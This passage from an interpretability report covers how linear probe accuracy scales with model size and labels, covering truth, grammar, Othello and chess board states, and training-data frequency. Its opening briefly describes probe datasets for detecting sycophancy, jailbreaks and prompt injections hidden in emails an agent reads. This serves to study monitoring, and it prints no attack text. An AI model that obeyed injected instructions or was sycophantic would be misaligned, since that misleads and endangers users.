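Three of the other five datasets cover *sycophancy* (agreement with a user's false claim), whether content breaks a given rule, and whether a request is harmful. The remaining two contain the same harmful and harmless requests, hidden in jailbreak prompts or in data that an AI agent reads, such as an email. In the rule dataset, the content stays the same and only the rule changes, so a probe that merely detects harm fails. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a harmless twin of each harmful request, which might ask about printing stage money instead of banknotes.

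The wording in both datasets still gives some clues to the labels. Of the more than 500,000 pairs in the harm dataset, about 7,400 more have "never" only on the harmful side than only on the harmless side, despite an effort to balance the vocabulary. In the truth dataset, a classifier shown a single statement scores 0.85 on people's given names, presumably because the right answer tends to resemble the full name. These clues are much weaker than those in the public datasets.

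Wu and Wei used two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the end of the prompt. The all-layer probe computes a weighted sum over every layer at each token, smooths these sums across tokens and takes the highest value. On a 7B model, the all-layer probe has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for the last-token probe.

### The size law

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on truth falls from 0.18 on Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 on the 72B model. If both size and error are on logarithmic scales, the seven points lie close to a straight line, which is the mark of a power law:

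E(*N*) = *A* *N*^(−α)

Here E is probe error and *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The constant *A* = 0.15 is the predicted error at one billion parameters, and α = 0.22 sets how quickly the error falls as size increases. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. Every model is within 0.012 of the line.

On a plot of AUROC, the same trend appears to level off. Under the law, going from 0.5B to 1B parameters raises AUROC by 0.025, and going from 36B to 72B raises it by only 0.010, although both doublings remove the same share of the remaining error.

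The trend is much less regular between neighbouring model sizes than across the full range. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of neighbouring sizes, the slope α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, where the negative value means that the larger model had the higher error. The slope settled only once the models spanned a factor of about ten in size. LLaMA-2-7B and 13B, which supply most of the evidence that truth becomes linearly decodable only above a certain size, differ by less than a factor of two.

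### The label law

A second law describes what happens with *D* labels:

E(*N*, *D*) = E(*N*) + (0.5 − E(*N*)) × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

The first term, E(*N*), is the error from the size law and now acts as a floor. Guessing gives an error of 0.5, so labels can reduce the error by at most 0.5 − E(*N*). The fraction is the share of that reduction that remains. It equals 1 with no labels and approaches 0 as the number of labels grows. It is one half when *D*√*N* equals *B*, so a 1B model needs *B* = 3,400 labels to get halfway to its floor. Because *D* and *N* enter the fraction only as *D*√*N*, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to reach the same fraction.

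This law fits more loosely than the first. Over 70 combinations of Qwen2.5 model and label count, its root-mean-square error is 0.030 and its largest is 0.115, which is large because the predicted error only runs from 0 to 0.5. The square root is also partly a convenience. When Wu and Wei fitted the exponent of *N* to the data, they got 0.51 on Qwen2.5, but the values ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 across the five families. The last-token probe improves more gradually with labels and needs one more constant to set the steepness of its curve.

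The form of the laws carries over to other families and tasks, but the constants vary widely. These are the values for the all-layer probe:

| Task | Family | Error after doubling model size | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Qwen3.5 | × 0.76 | 404 |
| Truth | Gemma-4 | × 0.79 | 1,252 |
| Truth | Qwen2.5 | × 0.86 | 3,427 |
| Truth | OLMo-3 | × 0.89 | 2,848 |
| Truth | Ministral-3 | × 0.93 | 1,449 |
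| Harmful request | Qwen2.5 | × 0.75 | 112 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 | × 0.75 | 1,326 |
| Jailbreak | Qwen2.5 | × 0.87 | 2,135 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen2.5 | × 0.88 | 111 |
| Rule violation | Qwen2.5 | × 0.89 | 2,388 |

Error falls with size in all 30 combinations of task and family, for both kinds of probe, and laws fitted to a family's smaller models predict the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. The support for a power law in particular comes mainly from Qwen2.5. OLMo-3 has only two sizes, which can't test a power law because any two points lie on a line, and the three sizes of Ministral-3 provide only a weak test. A smooth trend can also be weak. For rule violations in Gemma-4, α is 0.04, so doubling the model's size removes less than 3% of the error.

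### How a smooth law can look like an onset

The next table gives AUROCs for truth in Qwen2.5 with the all-layer probe. They are calculated, not measured, from the fitted label law with the rounded constants *A* = 0.15, α = 0.22 and *B* = 3,400.

| Model size | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 3B | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
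| 7B | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 32B | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 72B | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

If the pass mark is 0.80, a researcher with 1,000 labels would report that truth becomes decodable between 32B and 72B. With 10,000 labels, the onset moves to between 1.5B and 3B, and with a million, every model passes, so there is no onset. A researcher with 1,000 labels who tested only the smallest and largest models would find the smallest near chance and the largest clearly above it, and could easily mistake that difference for a new abstraction. Marks and Tegmark's datasets are in this range, with between 354 and about 2,000 statements each.

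In Wu and Wei's measurements, the onset falls between the same pairs of sizes at all three label counts. The 72B model needed about 480 labels to reach 0.80, and the 32B model needed 4,700. The 3B model needed 3,100, the 1.5B model 11,000 and the 0.5B model 310,000. The law understates the contrast at 1,000 labels, because the 72B model passed 0.85 at about 790. The earlier figures of 0.54 and 0.86 for the smallest and largest models differ from those in the table because they come from curves fitted to each model separately.

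The number of labels needed also doesn't fall steadily with model size. The 7B model needed 6,200 labels, twice as many as the 3B model, and the 14B model needed 2,100. With 4,000 labels, the 3B, 14B and 72B models pass, while the 7B and 32B models fail. Anyone who compared only the 3B and 7B models with that many labels would conclude that truth is decodable in the smaller model but not in the larger one.

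### Easier to read, or better informed?

A probe cannot find the truth of a statement that the model knows nothing about. Wu and Wei took their facts from Wikidata, an open database, and many are obscure. Part of the falling error on truth must therefore come from larger models knowing more facts, rather than from the truth becoming easier to read. The same applies to Gurnee and Tegmark's probes. For places in New York City, most of them obscure, the probes accounted for a 0.219 share of the variation at 7B and 0.359 at 70B.

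The sycophancy dataset should help here, because Wu and Wei kept only facts that the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model judged correctly, saying yes to the true statement and no to the false one. Size mattered more on this dataset, with the fitted error falling from about 0.15 at 0.5B to 0.02 at 72B. But the filter is weak. About 72,000 of roughly 576,000 truth pairs passed, or one in eight. A model answering yes or no at random would pass one pair in four, so many of the facts that passed may have been lucky guesses.

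The harm dataset is better evidence that smaller models' lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain their higher error. Telling whether somebody wants to pass off fake banknotes takes little specialist knowledge, yet error on that task falls as steeply with model size as error on sycophancy does.

Comparing the two probes also suggests that small models contain more information than a simple probe finds. On the 0.5B model, with a million labels, the all-layer probe beats the last-token probe on truth by 0.08 in AUROC. On the 32B and 72B models, its lead is less than 0.005. So some of the smallest model's information about truth is spread over other layers and tokens, while nearly all of it is available in one place in the largest models. As with space and time, curved boundaries made almost no difference. Replacing the linear last-token probe with a small neural network lowered the average AUROC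 across 13 models by 0.001.

### Grammar in 25 models

Even small language models are fairly good at grammar, which requires no knowledge of the world. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested 25 models from five families, from a 14-million-parameter Pythia model to Qwen3-14B. They trained difference-in-means probes on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested the probes on 67 datasets from a separate benchmark. Each dataset covers one grammatical contrast, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject.

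The researchers counted a probe as successful on a dataset if it did significantly better than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. Probes succeeded on nine of the 67 datasets (13.4%) for Pythia-14m and on 63 (94.0%) for Qwen3-14B. For every model except Pythia-14m, probes succeeded on at least 27 datasets. Model size predicted the success rate better than any other factor the researchers examined.

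All 25 models distinguish the sentences to some degree, assigning higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair more often than chance. Li and Kim compared this with how often the probe scores the grammatical sentence higher. In small models, the probe did worse than the model's own probabilities, by up to 13.4 percentage points. The gap shrank with size, and in some large models the probe did better, by up to 6.9 points. This comes close to directly demonstrating that readability rises smoothly with size, because the small models' outputs reflect the distinction but a simple linear probe recovers less of it.

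Li and Kim's study has weaknesses. They probe only the final layer, which is rarely the best one. In Wu and Wei's Qwen2.5 models, the best layer for decoding truth was always between 64% and 80% of the way through, and its advantage over the last layer was greatest in the smallest models. A final-layer probe will therefore tend to exaggerate the effect of size. The five families also differ in training data, and the threshold for "success" is low, since successful probes on English averaged about 67% accuracy in five of the strongest models.

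### Smooth averages made of abrupt parts

A plot of how accurately a probe tells true statements from false ones at each model size averages over many kinds of fact. Suppose a test set has 100 equally common kinds, and the probe's accuracy on each kind jumps from chance to perfect at a different model size. These jumps will raise the average in 100 small steps, so the curve will look smooth.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show that a series of abrupt gains can produce a power law. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently needed skills first, and that the *k*-th skill is needed in a share of cases proportional to *k*^(−(α+1)). A model that has learned the first *n* skills fails only in cases that need one of the others, and the total share of these cases is roughly proportional to *n*^(−α).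 If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the parameter count *N*, so the avoidable error is proportional to *N*^(−α). Wu and Wei's size law has the same form, so one would expect a straight line on logarithmic axes whether the gains were gradual or came as a long series of abrupt steps.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on small networks with 500 versions of an artificial task. In each version, the network had to say whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. Performance on a single version jumped at a certain network size, while the overall error followed a smooth power law. They also tracked millions of individual tokens of real language across Pythia models. The error on some tokens dropped at one size, but most improved at several sizes.

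The same pattern appears during training, when the model's size is fixed. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the overall training curve into parts and finds many sudden improvements that don't show in the average. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that the error on individual tokens tends to fall in one localized step, and that the timing of this step varies widely between tokens.

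None of the probing studies rules out abrupt changes in individual concepts. Wu and Wei report error only for the whole test set, not for each relation, such as birthplace or political party. Li and Kim report results for each contrast, but their pass-or-fail score makes any improvement look like a jump.

The data do rule out a larger change, the sudden appearance of a general sense of truth at some size between 0.5B and 72B in Qwen2.5. That should have helped with many relations at once and put a visible break in the curve, but the largest deviation from the line is 0.012, a tenth of the total fall in error. A sudden appearance below 0.5B remains possible, because Wu and Wei's smallest model already scores 0.82. The result that most resembles a jump, Ravulapalli and Chadha's on names and tasks in Pythia, lies between 410M and 1B, at the bottom of this range.

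### The older dispute over metrics

Researchers had already debated whether the scoring method creates such jumps in models' abilities, though not in what probes can decode. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, which makes it impossible to predict from the small models' performance. A representational onset fits the same pattern, because a linear probe can decode the concept in large models but not in small ones.

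In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from the metric. Suppose a model gets credit for a five-digit sum only if every digit is right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 across three models, the chance of a fully correct answer is that number to the fifth power, or 0.03, 0.17 and 0.59, so steady progress on single digits looks like a sudden ability to add. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models by the number of wrong digits instead, the jump disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large benchmark collection appeared under two metrics, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only for ranking the right option first.

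Small test sets also hid what smaller models could do. A model that is right 0.5% of the time will usually score zero on 100 questions. With more questions, every GPT-3 model scored above chance at arithmetic. A shortage of labels causes a similar problem during training, because a probe trained on too few examples from a small model appears to be guessing.

Critics answered that a smooth metric can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to scoring multiple-choice answers by the probability of the right option, because that probability can rise without the model getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. It objects to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities, for the same reason. On questions with four options, a model that always puts full confidence in the first one averages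 1.5, while a model that spreads its confidence evenly gets a better score of 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. The paper finds that some abilities stay at chance until a model's training error falls below a certain point, even under continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also points to tasks that still jump after the change of metric, including modular arithmetic and translation from French. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that the question depends on both a metric's mathematical form and how the metric relates to actual mastery of the task.

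AUROC holds up well against both objections. It is continuous, so it doesn't create an artificial jump the way an exact-match score does. It also depends only on whether positive examples rank above negative ones, so a probe can't raise it by becoming more confident about everything. Wu and Wei's smooth curve is therefore better evidence than a smooth Brier score would be. But the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues applies in full when a study of probes converts AUROC into a pass or fail, as Bao and colleagues did when they counted the topics on which a probe scored above 0.5.

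### Whether transfer also rises smoothly

Defenders of the abstraction view can fairly object that Wu and Wei tested their probes on the same kind of example they trained them on. Their truth test does hold out whole relations, so a probe trained on birthplaces and political parties might be tested on spouses. But every statement is a short affirmative sentence linking a subject to an answer, and every false one is made by swapping the answer. A probe that measured how strongly the model associates Darnell with the Army could do well without detecting truth at all. Marks and Tegmark introduced negations and other opposites to separate truth from association, and Wu and Wei's truth pairs contain none.

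The sycophancy dataset has one negated format out of ten, in which the user says that something is *not* the answer and the assistant agrees. A high overall score would not show that a probe can handle this format. For example, a probe could rank the other nine formats perfectly, give every negated example a middling score, and rank the negated examples in exactly the wrong order. It would get only the comparisons between two negated examples wrong, and these make up 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the total, so its AUROC would be 0.99.

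Direct evidence on transfer is mixed. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country, US state or decade at a time when training their probes, then tested the probes on the omitted data. They measured error as the fraction of other places that the probe put closer to the target's true position than it put the target itself, so guessing would give 0.5. For unseen countries the error was 0.170 at 7B, 0.156 at 13B and 0.164 at 70B, and for unseen states it stayed near 0.19. Larger models gave better maps of countries the probes had trained on, but didn't make places in unseen countries much easier to locate. Size helped more with dates, where the error on omitted years of headlines fell from 0.264 at 7B to 0.200 at 70B.

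For grammar, transfer clearly grows with model size. In a second experiment, Li and Kim trained each probe on a single kind of contrast and tested it on 40. The success rate ranged from 7.8% for Pythia-14m to 94.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and fell by about two points on average when they excluded tests on the phenomenon the probe was trained on. Size accounted for 59% of the differences between models. These results are the strongest evidence that generality, too, can build up across a range of sizes, although grammar has no equivalent of negation, where a narrower feature gives the wrong answer.

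When such a feature exists, both sides can be right about the same models. The truth feature could strengthen smoothly with size, as Wu and Wei's law suggests, and transfer would still jump at the size where the truth feature becomes stronger than the reversing feature, as in the earlier two-feature calculation.

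## The case that the small model was linear all along: board states

A linear probe can fail on a small model because the probe was trained on labels for the wrong distinction. The best-known example is a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first described its representation of the board as nonlinear, then about a year later as linear, although the model's weights were the same.

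### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs flip to that colour. One move can flip discs several squares away. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colours requires tracking every flip.

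In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer with a width of 512 on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received only the sequence of squares played and had to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because a copy trained without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had a test error rate of only 0.02%.

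To test whether the network represents the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they got wrong on an untrained network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer, which can fit curved boundaries, got as few as 1.7% wrong. These probes still got at least 25.4% wrong on the untrained network, so their extra flexibility alone does not explain the result. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

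### From black and white to mine and yours

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had not worked on the original study, suspected that the flexible probe was building the board out of simpler, linear features. The first clue, described in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, was a single neuron. It was active on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when those colors were reversed. In both cases, the player about to move owned the disc on E2 and the opponent owned the disc on D1.

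Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the weights that Li and colleagues had released and changed only the probes' labels. They labelled each square "mine" (holding a disc of the player about to move), "yours" (holding an opponent's disc) or "empty". The best linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for linear probes with the old labels and 98.7% for nonlinear ones.

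This result was not obvious beforehand. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both papers, had expected a genuinely nonlinear one.

### Why colour defeats a linear probe

Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, a disc's colour is the product of the two:

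| About to move | Disc belongs to | *m* | *t* | Colour = *m* × *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player about to move | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Player about to move | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

If the activations carry *m* and *t* along two separate directions, the four cases are the four points from the start of the report, and no line can separate the black cases from the white ones. Whatever weights a linear probe gives *m* and *t*, its average score for the two black cases equals its average for the two white ones, so no weighted sum can reproduce the product in all four cases.

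A line can still get three of the four cases right, but logistic regression will not find it if the cases are equally common. Colour is then uncorrelated with both *m* and *t*, so the best fit gives both zero weight and the probe guesses the colour of each disc at random. The published scores are close to what this predicts. Averaged over a game, about 46% of squares are empty, and these are easy to detect: Nanda and colleagues identified them with 98.9% accuracy after the network's first attention step. A probe that got every empty square right and guessed the colour of every disc would score 0.46 + 0.54/2, or 73%. Linear probes for colour scored 73.3% on the untrained network and, at best, between about 75% and 80% on the trained one.

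The nonlinear probe avoids the problem because |*m* + *t*| − 1 gives the right colour in all four cases. It can compute this with two hidden units, one active when *m* + *t* is positive and the other when it is negative. The network therefore only has to supply the owner of each disc and whose turn it is, and the probe can do the multiplication. Nanda suspected this had happened.

If the explanation is right, colour should become linearly decodable once *t* is fixed, because colour equals *m* whenever black is about to move and −*m* whenever white is. Nanda trained linear probes on only odd-numbered or only even-numbered moves. They were almost perfectly accurate on the kind of move they were trained on, and fairly accurate on the other kind once Nanda flipped their output.

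Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on the labels chosen, so trying new labels until a probe works might seem like cheating. Nanda and colleagues concede that what counts as a natural feature may be subjective. They imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. Evidence that the network computes with "mine" and "yours" makes them more than a convenient relabelling.

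### Editing the board

The main evidence is an intervention test that Li and colleagues designed for their nonlinear probe. In each of 1,000 positions, they chose one disc to recolour, then adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe reported the altered board. If the network uses this representation, it should now predict the legal moves on the altered board, even though its input moves have not changed.

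To score a case with *N* legal moves on the altered board, the researchers took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. For example, if nine moves were legal and the network's top nine included eight of them and one illegal move, that counted as two errors. The unedited network averaged 2.68 errors and the edited one 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 cases, whose altered boards could never arise in legal play, editing reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

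Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with addition. They added the probe's "mine" direction for a square to the residual stream at each layer to turn an opponent's disc on that square into the player's own. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

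The success of the earlier, more complicated edit had seemed to support a nonlinear representation, but it fits a linear one equally well. This is because the player to move is fixed within a single position, so changing a disc's colour and changing its owner are the same edit.

Later work on individual neurons also supports this. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, predicted each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation. The available questions covered whether a square was "mine", "yours" or "empty", which square the last move had used and which discs it had flipped. None referred to black or white, so the study shows that these terms describe many neurons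 well, but it doesn't test whether they do so better than black and white would.

The board representation doesn't account for everything the network does. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. The network may have a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. The network still responded to edits at this stage, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11.

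### How much of the board comes free

Garg re-analysed Othello-GPT in October 2026 and showed why the old score of 75% should not be read as partial success. The score does not mean that the network represents three-quarters of the board linearly, or that a larger one might be expected to represent the rest.

A *floor* is the best score that a chosen set of simple facts about the input allows, without any use of the network. A *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows, and the gap between them is the *headroom*. A probe score can then be expressed as a share of the headroom:

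(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello, the moves determine the board completely, so the ceiling is exactly 1. The floor depends on which simple facts are included. Garg tried three sets, each including the one before. The move number and the position of the square give a floor of 0.62. Adding whether a player moved on that square recently, and how far it is from the latest move, raises the floor to 0.66. Adding who placed a disc on the square, and how long ago, raises it to 0.80. This last set describes the board as it would look if no disc had ever flipped, so any score above 0.80 requires some information about flips.

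Garg then trained new probes on the original weights:

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor without flips | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

With the old labels, the linear probe does worse than a classifier that is given who placed each disc but ignores every flip, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. With the new labels, a linear probe on the same network recovers 92% of the accuracy that the classifier loses by ignoring flips. The 24-percentage-point gap between the probes' raw scores understates this difference.

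The comparison is slightly unfair to the linear probe, because the classifier that sets the floor could combine the facts nonlinearly. But a linear classifier with the same facts still scores 0.76, just above the probe. The choice of facts matters more, because against the lowest floor, which uses only move number and position, the old linear probe would recover 33% of the headroom and look moderately successful. Garg also trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions per square, which probably explains why the nonlinear probe falls so far short of the 98% that the original researchers reported.

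### One layer is enough for a linear probe

The relabelling shows that an eight-layer network had a linear representation, but not whether a smaller network could have one. For *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello networks with one to eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head (the part of an attention step that selects which earlier tokens to draw on), predicted legal moves about 95% of the time.

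A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" already worked on the one-layer network. In the eight-layer network, accuracy was 90.8% after the first layer and rose steadily to 99.5% by the sixth. Hazineh and colleagues found similar accuracy after the first layer in networks with one, four and eight layers, so a shallow network seems to represent the board about as well as the early part of a deep one. Measured from Garg's floor of 81% for these labels, 90.8% would be about half of the possible improvement and 99.5% would be 97% of it. The first layer therefore computes part of the effect of flips, or at least a good approximation to it, and later layers refine the result.

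With the old labels, black and white, a linear probe was no more accurate after the last layer of the eight-layer network (74.9%) than after the first (75.7%). Anyone who kept those labels and added layers, up to eight, would still have concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

The one-layer network fails the intervention test. Hazineh and colleagues altered its activations so that the probe decoded a different board, but its move predictions did not change to match. The same kind of edit worked on a network with four layers and one attention head. Linear decodability has no onset between one layer and eight, but the network's use of the board, as measured by these edits, begins between one layer and four.

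The likely reason is that no nonlinear step follows the edit. A move is legal only if a particular combination of squares holds the right discs, and checking that combination takes a nonlinear step. In a one-layer network, the layer is followed only by the linear step that turns activations into move scores, so a board that becomes readable after that layer comes too late to be of much use. Similarly, edits to the eight-layer network worked best in its middle layers and had no effect in the last two, although probes were most accurate in those two.

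The evidence from much larger networks is less direct. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven types of language model on Othello, from the smallest GPT-2 to models with seven billion parameters. They then took two models' final-layer activations on the same games and looked for a linear map from one set to the other. On random games, with the map found from matched examples, the average cosine similarity after mapping was between 0.74 and 0.93. If two networks are alike up to a linear map, a concept that is linearly decodable in one should be linearly decodable in the other, which would suggest that the linear board is not specific to one small transformer.

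However, Yuan and Søgaard did not train linear probes for the board, so the similarity could come from something else. Final-layer activations mostly serve to predict the next move, so two networks that predict similar moves will have similar activations there whether or not they share a board representation. The models Yuan and Søgaard compared had also been trained on only 20,000 random games each. After so little training, 24% to 38% of their top predictions were illegal, which makes it doubtful that they represented the board accurately.

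Within each type, larger models did make fewer illegal moves after training on 20,000 games. After training on all of the more than 20 million random games, every type, including the smallest, made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time.

### Two sizes of chess network

Chess offers a cleaner comparison of two sizes. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained an 8-layer network with 25 million parameters and a 16-layer network with 50 million on the same 16 million human games. Both have a width of 512, so they differ only in depth. Each received the written record of a game one character at a time. Linear probes then classified each square into one of 13 categories: empty, or one of the six kinds of piece belonging to either player.

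| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Squares classified correctly | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Same, for an untrained network | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Most accurate layer | 6 | 12 |
| Legal moves after removing a piece, without editing the activations | 41.0% | 40.5% |
| Legal moves after removing a piece, with the edit | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| Score against a weak chess engine | 46% | 64% |

The smaller network already represents the board state linearly. The error rate falls from 0.9% in the smaller network to 0.4% in the larger one, which fits a gradual improvement better than the appearance of a new representation, though two sizes can't show the shape of a trend. Here too, most of the raw score doesn't depend on training, since a probe on an untrained network gets three in four squares right.

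For the intervention, Karvonen picked a piece the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. The network then had to choose moves that would be legal if the piece were gone. The edit worked about equally well at both sizes.

Accuracy peaks three-quarters of the way through both networks, and the larger one doesn't match the smaller one's accuracy until layer 12. A researcher who compared the two at layer 6 would conclude that the board is harder to read in the larger network. In Othello, by contrast, accuracy after the first layer hardly depended on how many layers followed.

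The chess results do not independently test the new labels. Karvonen followed the Othello work and labelled pieces "mine" or "yours", but trained one set of probes for white's moves and another for black's. Within each set the turn never changes, so "mine" always means the same colour, and the old labels would have worked just as well. The probes show that each network represents the board linearly once the turn is known, but not that it uses the same direction for "my pawn" for both white and black.

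Size made more difference to how well the networks responded to steering. Karvonen computed a difference-in-means direction between strong players' games and weak players' games, and added it to the networks' activations as they played games that began with 20 random moves. The smaller network's score against the engine rose from 15.7% to 31.3%, and the larger one's from 16.7% to 43.2%. Both had been playing well below their ability, probably because random moves look like beginners' play, and the larger network had more ability to recover.

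Karvonen's networks also learned from human games, which had given worse results in the Othello work. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT on about 140,000 games from championships and online play, holding back a fifth for testing. The best nonlinear probe on this network got 9.4% of squares wrong, against 1.7% for the network trained on random games. The architecture was identical, so the difference must come from the data. Karvonen suspected that the human dataset was too small and used about 120 times as many games for chess.

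### From boards to language

In Othello, relabelling the board states, rather than enlarging the model, made them linearly decodable. The failed and successful linear probes used the same model weights. The case therefore shows that a failed linear probe may reflect the choice of labels rather than a nonlinear representation, but it provides little evidence about what happens to concepts as language models grow.

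The warning applies to language too. A linear probe will fail in the same way on any label whose sign is reversed by a second factor, unless the network has also computed the product and given it its own direction. A simple check is to train separate probes with the suspected factor held fixed at each value, as Nanda did for odd and even moves, and see whether they succeed with opposite directions. In LLaMA-2-13B, the truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements are opposite in this way.

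Finding such a pattern would not settle the argument about truth, though. "Mine" and "black" are equally specific descriptions of a disc, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. But if a small language model has a direction for how closely Paris is associated with France and none for whether a statement is true, the concept it represents linearly is narrower than truth. Relabelling would explain why the truth probe failed, but the larger model would still have an abstraction that the smaller one lacks.

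Othello also makes the right label unusually easy to find. The rules fix the state of every square, and the symmetry between the players suggests, at least in hindsight, labelling pieces as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. Researchers have no comparable guide for concepts like deception or harmfulness, so they can rarely be sure that they have tried the right label. Nanda points to another difference: Othello-GPT probably has more parameters than it needs to play legal moves, while language models always have fewer than they could use. A small language model may therefore lack the capacity to represent some concepts, which is much less likely in a network built for a single board game.

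## The case that data and training matter more than size

Size cannot explain why Othello-GPT represented the board less accurately after training on human games, or why truth probes worked much better on negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B than in Llama-2-7B. Both results fit the view that a concept becomes linearly decodable once a model has had enough of the right training, and that size matters mainly because it changes how much of that training the model needs.

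### One map for a whole relation

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* why some kinds of fact have a simple linear representation and others don't. For each of 25 relations, such as country to capital and musician to instrument, they looked for a single linear rule that works for every pair.

When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it computes an activation **s** for the name at some middle layer and a final activation **o** at the last token, from which it predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. For some relations, a single *affine map* (a matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant vector) nevertheless approximates all of them:

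**o** ≈ *W***s** + **b**

The matrix *W* and the vector **b** are the same for every musician. To find *W*, the researchers measured how the final activation responds to small changes in **s** and averaged these rates of change over eight examples. The vector **b** is the average difference between the final activation and *W***s**.

The *causality score* tests whether an approximate inverse of the map can be used to change the model's answer. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers take the difference between the final activations for the two instruments. They use an approximate inverse of *W* to calculate the change in **s**, the model's activation for the name, that would produce that difference, and then add that change to **s**. The score is the share of such edits that switch the model's prediction to the other example's answer. Merullo and colleagues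 also measured how often the map and the model predict the same word, but they relied on this less because a barely trained model that gives nearly the same answer to everything is easy to match.

This kind of map differs from a linear probe because it turns a subject's activation into an answer's activation. Results about capitals and instruments therefore apply to concepts like truth or deception only by analogy.

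### How often is often enough

The developers of OLMo, an open model family, publish its training data in the order the models saw it, so Merullo and colleagues could count how often each subject and its answer had appeared in the same training sequence. They did this at eight points between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. Across relations, the average count correlated at 0.82 with the causality score, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appeared and 0.59 for how often the answer did. Seeing France and Paris together therefore seems to matter more than seeing either one often.

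The researchers counted a relation as nearly perfectly linear if its causality score was above 0.9. Relations reliably passed that score once their pairs had co-occurred, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (an older model with six billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B, no matter how early in training this happened. If a relation's pairs co-occur 50,000 times, spread evenly over 2 trillion tokens, they reach OLMo-7B's threshold after 40 billion tokens and OLMo-1B's after 160 billion.

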